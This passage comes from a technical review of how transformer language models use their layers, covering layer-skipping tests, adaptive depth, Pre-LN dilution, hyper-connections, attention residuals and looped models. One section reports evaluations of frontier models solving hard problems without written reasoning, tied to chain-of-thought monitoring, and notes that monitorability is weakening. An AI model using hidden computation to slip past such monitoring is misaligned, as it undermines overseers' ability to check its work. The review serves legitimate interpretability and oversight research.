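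They applied this to groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models. In Pythia-6.9B, training raised the measure from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. The measure can exceed 1 because the parts can partly cancel. For every model and group size, removing the joint component also increased perplexity more than removing a random vector of the same length. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint component raised perplexity 809-fold, while removing the random vector raised it twofold. In Amber-7B, another open research model, the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05.

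Layers with more similar states tended to have weaker joint effects, but the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to −0.19 in another. Similarity also did not reliably predict which layers could be removed from Amber-7B with the least harm. Removing the pair with the most similar states raised the model's perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least similar pair raised it only to 26.9.

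These results make it unlikely that the layers make independent corrections. They can still fit the weak dependence that Csordás and colleagues found in the second half, because the joint effects in Pythia-410M were concentrated in a band of fairly early layers. However, Kim and Lim mostly tested neighbouring layers. In their experiments, as in others that skip layers, a layer may change its update because its input has become unfamiliar, even if it doesn't normally use the missing layer's result.

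### The gain from adding layers

Measuring the benefit of depth avoids having to interpret internal states. Liu and colleagues did this by fitting the loss of about 200 language models with the formula

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}}+\frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}}+\frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}}+\mathcal{L}_0.$$

Here $m$ is the width of the residual stream, $L$ the number of layers, $D$ the amount of training data, and $\mathcal{L}_0$ the loss that no model can avoid. The estimated exponent for depth was 1.2 ± 0.3, so the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly proportional to $1/L$. If that part is 0.10 with 32 layers, it would be about 0.05 with 64 and 0.025 with 128, so each doubling reduces the loss by about half as much as the previous one.

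This exponent alone is weak evidence of what the extra layers do. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network followed a smooth path, the exponent rose to about 3 after enough training. When its layers had unrelated weights, the exponent stayed near 1. The researchers conclude that layers in language models probably reduce errors by averaging. But the networks imitating a smooth path also had an exponent near 1 early in training, so the conclusion depends on the language models having trained for long enough. The researchers also accept that another mechanism could produce the same exponent.

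The benefit also depends on the architecture. Wang and colleagues found that making a model deeper and narrower, with about the same number of parameters, helped some residual designs but not others. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models from a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones scored higher, even after accounting for width. They didn't account for the amount of training data, so part of the advantage may come from differences in training.

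## Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that makes little use of its later layers on average might still need them for difficult problems, as the staged description predicts. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) calls depth use adaptive when the effective depth used to produce an answer grows with task difficulty.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

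Suppose a text says that Ann's mother is Beth, Beth's brother is Carl, and Carl's son is Dan. A model that works out Dan's relation to Ann from left to right first combines "mother" and "brother" into "uncle", then "uncle" and "son" into "cousin". If layer 10 does the first step, the second can't happen before layer 11. This is true even if the two steps happen at different tokens, because a layer can use only the results of earlier layers from other tokens.

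A chain of relations doesn't have to be solved from left to right, though. A model could combine eight relations in pairs, giving four results, then two, then one. That takes three rounds instead of seven, and doubling the length of the chain adds only one round. An experiment that compares short chains with long ones may therefore have to detect a difference of only a few layers. Pairing works for family relations because "brother's son" can be combined into "nephew" without knowing whose brother it is. It works less well when one lookup depends on the result of another, as with the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country.

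In 2022, William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith showed that, for arbitrarily long inputs, an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit, a network of simple gates that each output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. The circuit can use more gates for a longer input, but the number it runs in sequence stays within a fixed limit. Such circuits can add and sort numbers. Complexity theorists generally believe that these circuits can't follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, and if so, a fixed-depth transformer can't either. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can solve the cup problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, much as in the pairing example.

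These results don't show whether a 32-layer model can follow ten swaps. It might have enough layers to do so, or it might have memorised common cases.

Written reasoning gives a model more serial steps. Once the model has written an intermediate result as a token, the next forward pass can use it from the first layer onwards. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens can pass information through up to 3,200 layers in sequence. In another paper, from 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an idealised transformer can solve the cup problem at any length if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from AI companies and other organisations, argues that sufficiently long serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through written text.

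Csordás and colleagues point out two drawbacks of having models write out intermediate steps. The written text can contain only discrete symbols, and models learn to write only the steps that people write out. Scientific papers, for example, rarely show their arithmetic. Models therefore have to do some calculations within a single pass, where harder ones might take more layers.

### A score for how late the work happens

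Csordás and colleagues summarised where a model does its work with a depth score,

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m},$$

which is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$. They took importance from the version of their layer-skipping test that measures effects on later tokens. If a three-layer model has importances of 3, 2 and 1, its score is 1.67. If they are 1, 2 and 3, the score rises to 2.33.

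The score didn't rise with difficulty in either MATH, a set of mathematics problems, or MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several linked facts. The test used 20 random examples for each difficulty level in MATH and for each number of steps in MQuAKE.

This test can miss late-layer computation because it counts only effects on later tokens. If a hard calculation runs up to layer 60 but affects only the next word, the late layers add nothing to the score. The score also depends on each layer's relative importance, so it stays the same if a hard problem makes every layer twice as important. A whole problem's difficulty rating may also be a poor guide to the difficulty of single tokens, because a long solution can consist of many easy steps.

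In a second test, on individual prompts, the researchers replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state and checked whether the answer changed. This shows how late in the stack the model still needs information from that token. If the model worked through a chain of sums from left to right, it should need the last number until a later layer than the first. But in an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens stayed about equally important until the middle of the stack. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but they also showed no sign of useful computation on the prompt's tokens in the second half of the stack.

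The test doesn't entirely rule out later steps. If attention had copied all the numbers to the final token by layer 16, the model could still add them there one after another in layers 17 to 25, and erasing the original numbers after layer 16 would do no harm. But this would require the late layers to depend on each other, and the same researchers found little such dependence in the second half of the layers.

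Whether a model uses more layers on harder problems may depend more on its training than on its architecture. Csordás and colleagues also trained models of 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics problems. In the four examples they examined, deeper calculations did use more layers, both in standard transformers and in a design that reuses its layers. Models that were not trained to predict the questions used more of their layers on the answers, perhaps because they didn't have to use capacity on unpredictable text. On a set of longer multiplication and division problems, this change also raised the standard transformer's accuracy from 41% to 48%. Fine-tuning a Llama model, by contrast, mostly failed to produce the same pattern. A standard transformer can evidently learn to use more layers on harder problems, but ordinary training on text may not teach it to do so.

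### Three tasks and three thresholds

Hu and colleagues looked for the effect of difficulty across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, with the primary-school problems in GSM8K and a 2024 high-school mathematics contest called AIME. For each task they found the layer at which the model crossed each of their three thresholds, and divided its position by the number of layers. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the ratios were:

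| Threshold | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between update and state turns positive | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logit lens's divergence falls below half its maximum | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Overlap of top five tokens exceeds 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The first ratio rises from HellaSwag to the mathematics tasks, while the other two fall. Changing the task moves each threshold by at most three layers, whereas switching from the first threshold to the third on GSM8K alone moves the transition by 13. Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more depth for harder tasks. The figures rule out a large, consistent shift in these thresholds, but a real shift of two or three layers would be hard to tell from noise.

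Smaller models gave even less stable results. By the divergence threshold, the transition in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B came at 75% of its depth on HellaSwag, 89% on AIME and an implausibly early 7% on GSM8K. By the cosine threshold on GSM8K, the ratio was 0.61, 0.43, 0.65 and 0.73 in the four base models, from smallest to largest, though the researchers also describe it as stable across model sizes.

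Hu and colleagues got more consistent results when they compared reasoning models with their base models. If DeepSeek's training on long chains of reasoning had trained the Qwen models to use more layers in each pass, they should have crossed the thresholds at later layers. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model never crossed a threshold later than its base model on any of the three tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' better results to longer written reasoning, which fits the theory that each written token gives the model another pass through its layers. But we can't tell from the thresholds whether training changed what each layer computes.

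### Family stories of known length

Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly by generating short family stories in which the answer depended on a chain of 2 to 10 relations, with no irrelevant details. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence about how two people were related, which the model had to complete with a single word such as "grandson". The model therefore had to do the last part of the work in one forward pass at one token. They wrote 100 stories for each chain length and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from five model families.

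In every model, the logit lens gave family words a very high probability at a layer about two-thirds of the way up. In most of the smaller models, the correct answers to short and long stories started to appear at the same layer. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the answers to short stories appeared several layers earlier than the answers to long ones.

This is evidence that easy answers become readable in earlier layers, but it doesn't establish that hard answers take more serial steps. Suppose the correct word trails a wrong one by 4 points at layer 20. If each layer after that adds 1 point to the correct word's score in an easy story and half a point in a hard one, the correct word catches up at layer 24 in the easy story and layer 28 in the hard one. The model could be applying the same operations in the same layers to both stories, with weaker evidence for the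 hard answer.

The model's final answer can also differ from one readable at an earlier layer. On ten-relation stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last one, where its top prediction was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this was partly because the model had been trained with a different prompt format.

Their second test used activation patching to see when information moves between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then copied a single state from the original run into the changed run, and measured how far this restored the original answer:

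$$R = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}\right\}.$$

Here $D$ is the original answer's logit minus the new answer's logit. If $D$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, the recovery score is 0.5.

Patching the changed word restores the answer only before information from that word has moved to other tokens, and patching the final token restores it only after the information required for the answer has arrived there. In the layers in between, where neither patch works well, the information is moving between tokens.

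In longer stories, other tokens generally read the changed word at earlier layers. The pretrained models therefore tended to use more layers to move information by starting sooner. This differs from the simple prediction that harder problems push work into later layers. The final token also gathered its information earlier in longer stories, but this second pattern disappeared with a wider mix of relations.

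The main patching stories contained only brothers and sisters before the change, so they are a limited test of serial reasoning. A sibling's sibling is usually still a sibling, so lengthening the chain hardly makes the problem more difficult. Longer stories also have more token positions that could attend to the changed relation, which might by itself make the information spread sooner. The changed relation was still read earlier with the wider mix of relations, so the use of siblings alone can't explain the effect.

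### What fine-tuning changes

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using only the final word as the training signal. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with LoRA, which trains small additions to existing weight matrices. They applied LoRA only to attention. To stop the models from memorising particular families, they replaced all names with labels such as "Person1".

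| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Solves new stories of the lengths used in training | yes | yes |
| Solves longer stories, with 11 to 15 relations | yes | less accurately |
| Keeps its general language ability | yes | no |
| Answers to long stories become readable later | little sign of it | yes, especially in larger models |
| Uses more layers to move information in longer stories | yes | yes, over more of the stack |

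The models that most clearly used more layers for harder problems had lost their ability to model ordinary language. The researchers suggest that a general model needs its early layers for tasks such as joining word fragments, which leaves fewer layers for a long chain. They also suggest that fully fine-tuned models fail on longer stories because they have learned to use all their layers on stories of the lengths they saw in training.

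The LoRA models solved 15-relation stories without needing noticeably later layers for the answer. A model that used another layer for each relation couldn't do this. The models may combine relations in pairs, which takes only four rounds for 15 relations, the same number as for ten. Patching showed that information from earlier relations reached later family words before the story's end, so some of the combining may happen at those words. Another possible explanation is that the models use shortcuts, because the stories cover only three generations and the longer ones necessarily contain more siblings.

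### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Hu and colleagues partly to how each study defined difficulty. HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME differ in subject, style and answer length as well as difficulty, while the family stories differ mainly in length. A model also might not attempt the extra steps that a contest problem requires.

Averaging over tokens could also hide an effect. Gupta and colleagues found that nouns and verbs become a model's top guess many layers later than words like "the", and a written solution contains both kinds. If five tokens in a 100-token solution need ten extra layers when the problem is hard, the average moves by only half a layer. The depth score has a different problem because it relies on the largest effect at any tested position. If easy solutions also contain a token that is very sensitive to a late layer, that layer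 will look important at every level of difficulty.

Model choice probably explains less. Curth and colleagues found the adaptive pattern in the larger models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The other two studies included models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which should have shown the pattern more strongly if size were the main cause.

The results also agree more than the conclusions suggest. A delay of several layers in a controlled task is compatible with measured thresholds that shift by up to three layers when the task changes. The family stories are the better test, and they support modest adaptation to difficulty in some models. None of the three studies found a pretrained model whose answers appear one layer later for each added step.

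### Hard problems without written steps

All these experiments used open models that are small by the standards of late 2026. Frontier models can now solve much harder problems without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures this ability because overseers often read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

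The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.

More layers in sequence could explain part of this jump. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Astra uses recurrent depth, in which information from a later layer returns to an earlier one before the model outputs a token. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The jump from 6 to 40 minutes is probably much larger than any increase in depth.

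OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes also help. A better-trained model could do more in each layer, recognise a familiar type of problem, or try several approaches at once in the same layers.

The time a person spends on a problem is also a poor measure of how many serial steps it takes. A student might spend 35 minutes looking for the right substitution and 5 minutes applying it. A model that recognises the substitution at once would only have to apply it. An answer without written working can also take more than one forward pass, since a three-token number takes three passes to produce.

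The frontier results show that the layers can do a great deal before any reasoning appears in the text, so the weak effects in smaller models do not establish a limit on what a forward pass can compute. But these results compare different models, while adaptive depth is about whether a single model uses more layers on harder problems. Astra might use nearly all its layers on easy and hard problems alike. Finding out would require layer-by-layer tests like those on the family stories, with access to the model's internal states.

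## Does the residual design make later layers weak?

In a standard model, the late layers' updates are small relative to the residual stream and depend little on one another. The model may have nearly finished computing its output by then, or the Pre-LN design may weaken late layers regardless of what the task requires. If the design is the cause, changing how layers add to the stream should make the late layers stronger, even with the same training data and number of parameters.

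### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame Pre-LN. (This is a different Sun from the one who rearranged Llama 2's layers.) Their argument has four steps:

1. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the variance of the stream's numbers, $\sigma_l^2$, grows with depth.
2. Normalisation divides the state by $\sigma_l$ before attention or the MLP reads it, so every layer receives an input of standard size, however large the stream has become.
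3. The layer's output therefore also has a roughly standard size, and makes up less and less of the growing stream.
4. Normalisation also divides any change in the state by $\sigma_l$, so later layers respond less to a change of a given size.

If $g_l$ is attention or the MLP as a function of its normalised input, the Jacobian is

$$J_l = I + \frac{\partial g_l}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}.$$

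The last factor shrinks like $1/\sigma_l$, so $J_l$ approaches the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every disturbance unchanged. For example, if $g_l$ doubles any change in its input, a disturbance of 0.1 grows to 0.3 when $\sigma_l = 1$ but only to 0.12 when $\sigma_l = 10$.

Training could counteract this by giving later layers larger weights. But Csordás and colleagues point out that most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages large weights.

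How much the later layers weaken depends on how fast the variance grows. Sun and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the growth is between linear and exponential. They use the exponential case to argue that the deepest layers do almost nothing, but that case is hard to reconcile with the third step. If the variance doubled at every layer, the stream's length would grow by about 41% each time, so each update would be at least 41% as long as the stream. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth instead. The relative size of the updates then falls only as one over the square root of depth, as in the earlier example of perpendicular updates.

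Sun and colleagues also show that the average Jacobians of Llama 2 7B look increasingly like the identity matrix in later layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they averaged over tokens. If a layer responds to the same change with +0.3 at one token and −0.3 at another, the average is zero. Many tiny entries can also add up. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, random entries of typical size 0.01 would be nearly invisible on a heat map, but together they could change some disturbances by more than their own length.

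Sun and colleagues' best evidence comes from two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they normalise. One uses Pre-LN and the other uses Post-LN, an older design that normalises the stream itself after each addition, so the stream can't keep growing. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first made little difference to accuracy on a set of science questions. In the Post-LN model, the early layers were expendable and the later layers mattered more. The position of the normalisation can evidently change which layers matter, at least in a small model. But Post-LN is hard to train, and their one-billion-parameter version failed to learn.

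### Scaling by the square root of depth

Sun and colleagues propose a simple remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by a factor that shrinks with depth:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h_l) \;\to\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l).$$

The factor is 1 at the first layer, 0.25 at the 16th and 0.18 at the 32nd. In a 130-million-parameter model, it cut the variance at the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. Perplexity also fell:

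| Model | Pre-LN | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style, 130M parameters | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| LLaMA-style, 1B parameters | 17.02 | 15.71 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.62 | 19.57 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model, the training loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50, although that model was trained on only about three tokens per parameter. Removing deep layers also did more damage to the scaled 130-million-parameter model than to the original.

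The scaling makes the inputs to later layers smaller, so it isn't obvious why it should strengthen those layers. If the updates are perpendicular and each layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the 32nd update is about 9% as long as the stream, compared with 18% without scaling. Any benefit to the later layers must therefore come from how the scaling changes training.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), however, applied three measures of depth use and found no discernible improvement from LayerNorm Scaling, which seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. Models that gained layers during training made more use of their depth, with or without the scaling. So the training procedure also affects how much the late layers do, even when the residual design stays the same.

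*LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, compared models with up to 512 layers. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256. The gains in perplexity may be real, but they are poor evidence that the scaling works by making deep layers more useful.

### Replacing the residual sum

Two newer designs change the sum itself. The first, hyper-connections, gives each token several parallel residual streams, usually four. In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, a layer computes

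$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,f_l(A_l X_l),$$

where each row of $X_l$ is one stream. The learned weights in $A_l$ determine what the layer reads from the streams, those in $C_l$ determine where it writes its output, and $B_l$ mixes the streams. With a single stream and all three set to 1, this is the ordinary residual equation.

Suppose there are two streams, one holding the number 100 and the other 0. A layer reads the first stream and writes its result, 1, to the second. A later layer that reads only the second stream receives 1. In an ordinary residual stream, the result would be added to the 100, so the later layer would receive 101. *Depth Memory* (2026) interprets hyper-connections as a memory in which $C_l$ determines where a layer stores its result and $A_l$ determines what it retrieves.

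The extra freedom can make training unstable. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the repeated mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model. The paper's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, so mixing preserves the average of the streams. With four streams, this version added 6.7% to training time.

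The second design, attention residuals, lets each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers. An ordinary model gives every earlier update a weight of 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace this with

$$h_l = \alpha_{l}^{\mathrm{emb}}\,h_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,f_i(h_i).$$

A softmax sets the weights $\alpha$ separately for each token, and they sum to 1. A layer can, for example, give layer 5's output a weight of 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for all the other outputs. Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues also propose a block version, which adds up the outputs within each block of layers as usual and lets later layers weight the block totals. In a model with 48 billion parameters, attention residuals made the layers' outputs more even in size across depth and improved the results on every task the researchers tried.

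Several large models from 2026 use these designs, according to their makers:

- DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses mHC.
- *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified mHC with four streams, which rescales what layers write in order to prevent extreme values at large depth.
- Kimi (2026) announced that its K3 model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses attention residuals, and the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), confirms this.
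- *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the block version, with attention and the expert network that replaces the MLP counting as separate layers and eight of these in each block.

Findings from Llama, Pythia and GPT-2 therefore may not carry over to these models. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adds that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and don't transfer directly to models with several streams.

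### Trading width for depth

These models also differ in many other ways, so their results can't show what the residual design contributes. Wang and colleagues designed DepthBench to isolate its effect. They trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each on the same 8 billion tokens of educational web text, tuning the learning rate for each design. Within each design, they varied only the balance of depth and width, so models with more layers had a narrower residual stream. The 16-layer models had 1,216 numbers per state, and the 32-layer models had 896.

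| Design | Validation loss, 16 layers | Validation loss, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Attention residuals, full version | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

Doubling the depth made the Pre-LN model worse and the two newer designs better. At 32 layers, perplexity was about 16.2 with Pre-LN and about 14.9 with hyper-connections. The newer designs kept improving up to 70 layers. LayerNorm Scaling and the other changes to normalisation gave weak or inconsistent trends.

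Each extra layer made the Pre-LN models narrower, so the result means that the extra layers helped less than the lost width would have, not that they were useless. Narrower models also need fewer parameters for their embeddings and output matrix, which leaves more for the layers. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by fixing the number of parameters in the layers at about 300 million, and they found the same pattern.

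The versions that need fewer resources or are more stable in large models benefited less from depth. Block attention residuals reached their best loss, 2.715, at 20 layers and rose to 2.730 at 32. The constrained hyper-connections did best at 24 layers. DeepSeek-V4 and AliceAI use these versions, so they are weak evidence that large models now make better use of depth.

Wang and colleagues suggest a cause in each case. In the block version, layers before the end of the first block gave almost no weight to the block's running total, so each layer's input was still mostly the embedding. This affected the first eight layers of the 32-layer model.

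In mHC, repeated mixing makes the streams more alike, much as repeated averaging draws tokens together in the simplified models of attention. This mixing is a contraction towards equal streams, although layers keep writing new differences into them. The contraction acts on the differences between a single token's streams, so it doesn't imply that the token's overall state settles.

Results at larger scales are also mixed. At 1.6 billion parameters, full attention residuals still favoured deeper models among those with 28 to 54 layers. Hyper-connections showed no clear benefit at that size, and one 500-million-parameter run became unstable. Wang and colleagues think hyper-connections may need the learning rate tuned more finely at each scale.

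### Whether the late layers do more

A lower loss could come from better training rather than more useful late layers. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated two interventions on their 32-layer models, ignoring the first quarter of the layers. They skipped one layer and measured how much each later update changed, using the measure of Csordás and colleagues. They also swapped pairs of layers and measured the change in loss.

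| Share of pairs of late layers | Pre-LN | Hyper-connections | Full attention residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping one changes the other's update by more than 45% | about 1% | about 7% | about 16% |
| Swapping them changes the loss by more than 15% | about 8% | about 35% | about 46% |

These models were trained on the same text and had nearly the same number of parameters, so the weak dependence between late layers in the Pre-LN model can't come from the text alone. Still, most pairs fell below both thresholds in every design. Deleting single layers gave a different result for hyper-connections. As in the Pre-LN model, only the first layer was crucial for answering science questions, and removing most later layers did modest damage. More layers mattered in the model with full attention residuals.

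How the decoded prediction changed from layer to layer also depended on the design. With the logit lens, the Pre-LN model's predictions moved steadily towards the final one, as iterated refinement would suggest, while those of the model with full attention residuals moved much less steadily. However, the model with full attention residuals has no running sum to decode, so Wang and colleagues decoded the mixture that the next layer was about to read. That mixture may contain information needed for an intermediate step and leave out much of what bears on the next word. The uneven path could therefore reflect differences in what each layer reads, rather than the prediction getting better and worse.

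These layer measurements also depend on training choices. Wang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone could alter them.

### Reused layers and unpredictable questions

The training target may matter as well. Csordás and colleagues tested this with the small mathematics models they trained from scratch. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, which applies the same group of layers repeatedly and activates only some of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. A standard transformer that learns an operation at layer 5 must learn it again to use it at layer 15, while MoEUT's shared weights make the operation available at every repetition.

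Both designs used more of their layers on the answers when they didn't have to learn to predict the questions as well. Accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems also rose, especially for MoEUT:

| | Also predicts the question | Predicts only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

MoEUT used more of its layers than the standard transformer even when it had to predict the questions, but in that case its answers were less accurate. Using more layers therefore doesn't guarantee better results. MoEUT differs from the standard model in its experts as well as its shared weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the sharing contributes. It does suggest that ordinary language modelling, in which much of the text is hard to predict, may itself lead models to use their late layers to adjust probabilities.

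### Small updates without settling

Weak late layers are particularly poor evidence for attractors. Near an attracting fixed point, updates are small because the state is already close to that point, and they should grow if a perturbation moves the state away. In the curse of depth, updates are small only relative to the residual stream, and a layer whose Jacobian is close to the identity leaves a perturbation almost unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B fits the curse of depth better, since the angle between its successive states shrinks with depth while the updates get larger.

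The results also weaken the case that predicting text naturally leads late layers to make many small refinements. When models were trained on the same text with a different residual design, their late layers depended more on each other and on their order, which is closer to staged computation. If Llama's late layers build little on each other, this may partly be because Pre-LN makes new results hard to pick out from a large stream, rather than because there was nothing left to compute.

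But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the sharp drop in relative update size near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Training has evidently shaped the late layers too. Loss rose in Gromov and colleagues' pruned models, which shows that the late layers' small updates still improve the prediction.

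## Do models that reuse their layers reach fixed points?

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times in one forward pass. Because it repeats a single map, the textbook definitions of a fixed point and an attractor apply to it directly. Several looped language models settle, but at least one doesn't. The reasons for this difference help show what an ordinary model would need in order to settle.

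### From repeated blocks to solved equilibria

*Universal Transformers* (2018) introduced the basic design. One shared block revises the states of all the tokens in parallel, and can do so any number of times. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that the states of such models tend to converge as the repetitions increase. They proposed skipping the repetitions and solving directly for the state where they would end,

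$$z^* = f(z^*; x),$$

where $f$ is the shared block and $x$ is the input text.

The solver looks for a state at which $g(z) = f(z;x) - z$ is zero. If $f(z;x) = 0.5z + x$ and $x = 1$, the fixed point is 2. Applying $f$ repeatedly from 0 takes eight steps to come within 0.01 of 2. Newton's method also uses the slope of $g$, which is −0.5, and reaches the fixed point in one step, $0 - 1/(-0.5) = 2$. A real block is nonlinear, so Newton's method takes several steps. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which avoids calculating the full Jacobian at each step.

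Training usually requires storing every intermediate state, to work out how each use of the weights affected the output. At an equilibrium this isn't necessary. If $z^* = wz^* + x$, differentiating both sides with respect to the weight $w$ gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dw} = z^* + w\frac{dz^*}{dw}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dz^*}{dw} = \frac{z^*}{1-w}.$$

With $w = 0.5$ and $z^* = 2$, the answer is 4, and the path to the equilibrium doesn't enter the calculation. For a full model with weights $\theta$, loss $\mathcal{L}$ and Jacobian $J_f$ at the equilibrium, the formula becomes

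$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z^*}\,(I - J_f)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

Memory use therefore stays constant however many steps the solver takes, and Bai and colleagues reduced it by up to 88%.

An equilibrium found by a solver isn't necessarily an attractor. For example, Newton's method finds the fixed point of $x \to 2x - 2$ in one step, although repeatedly applying the map moves nearby points away from it.

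### Which looped models settle

Most newer looped language models run a few ordinary layers (the prelude), then the loop, then a few more ordinary layers (the coda). *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Four of its eight layers form the loop, so running the loop 32 times gives it the depth of a 132-layer model. The loop starts from random noise, and the number of loops varied during training.

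*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares Huginn with three other models. Other researchers made one of these, Retrofitted Llama, by turning some of Llama 3.2 1B's layers into a loop and training the model further.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Typical loops in training | Input added at every loop | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
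| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | no | no |

They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far the state at each loop was from the state at the last one. That distance is always zero at loop 128, so what matters is how early it falls. It fell quickly in three of the models, while Ouro kept drifting. Ouro's steps from one loop to the next shrank to a low level, but shrinking steps don't guarantee convergence. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit.

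There is also evidence of attraction in Huginn. Geiping and colleagues started it from several random states and found that a token followed much the same pattern each time. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Ha, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) added noise partway through the loops, with a length 10% of the state's. Each further loop reduced the disturbance to about 89% of its previous size. At that rate, about 3% of it would remain after 32 loops.

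Tokens converge at different speeds. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a Huginn token as converged once further loops change its state by less than 2% and finds that later tokens can converge before earlier ones.

However, convergence doesn't show that the loops are useful. In one of Geiping and colleagues' failed training runs, the block learned to ignore the state it received, so it reached its fixed point after one pass and the model predicted text equally well with one loop or 32.

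### Each layer has its own fixed point

Layers keep changing the state even after a loop settles. If we feed the output of the third map in the earlier example back into the first, the loop applies $0.5x+1$, $0.5x-3$ and $0.5x+4$ in turn. Starting from 0, successive loops end at 2.75, 3.09 and 3.14, approaching 22/7. Once the loop has settled, the state passes through about 2.57, −1.71 and 3.14 each time. The second and third maps each still move it by more than 4, but the three maps' changes add up to zero.

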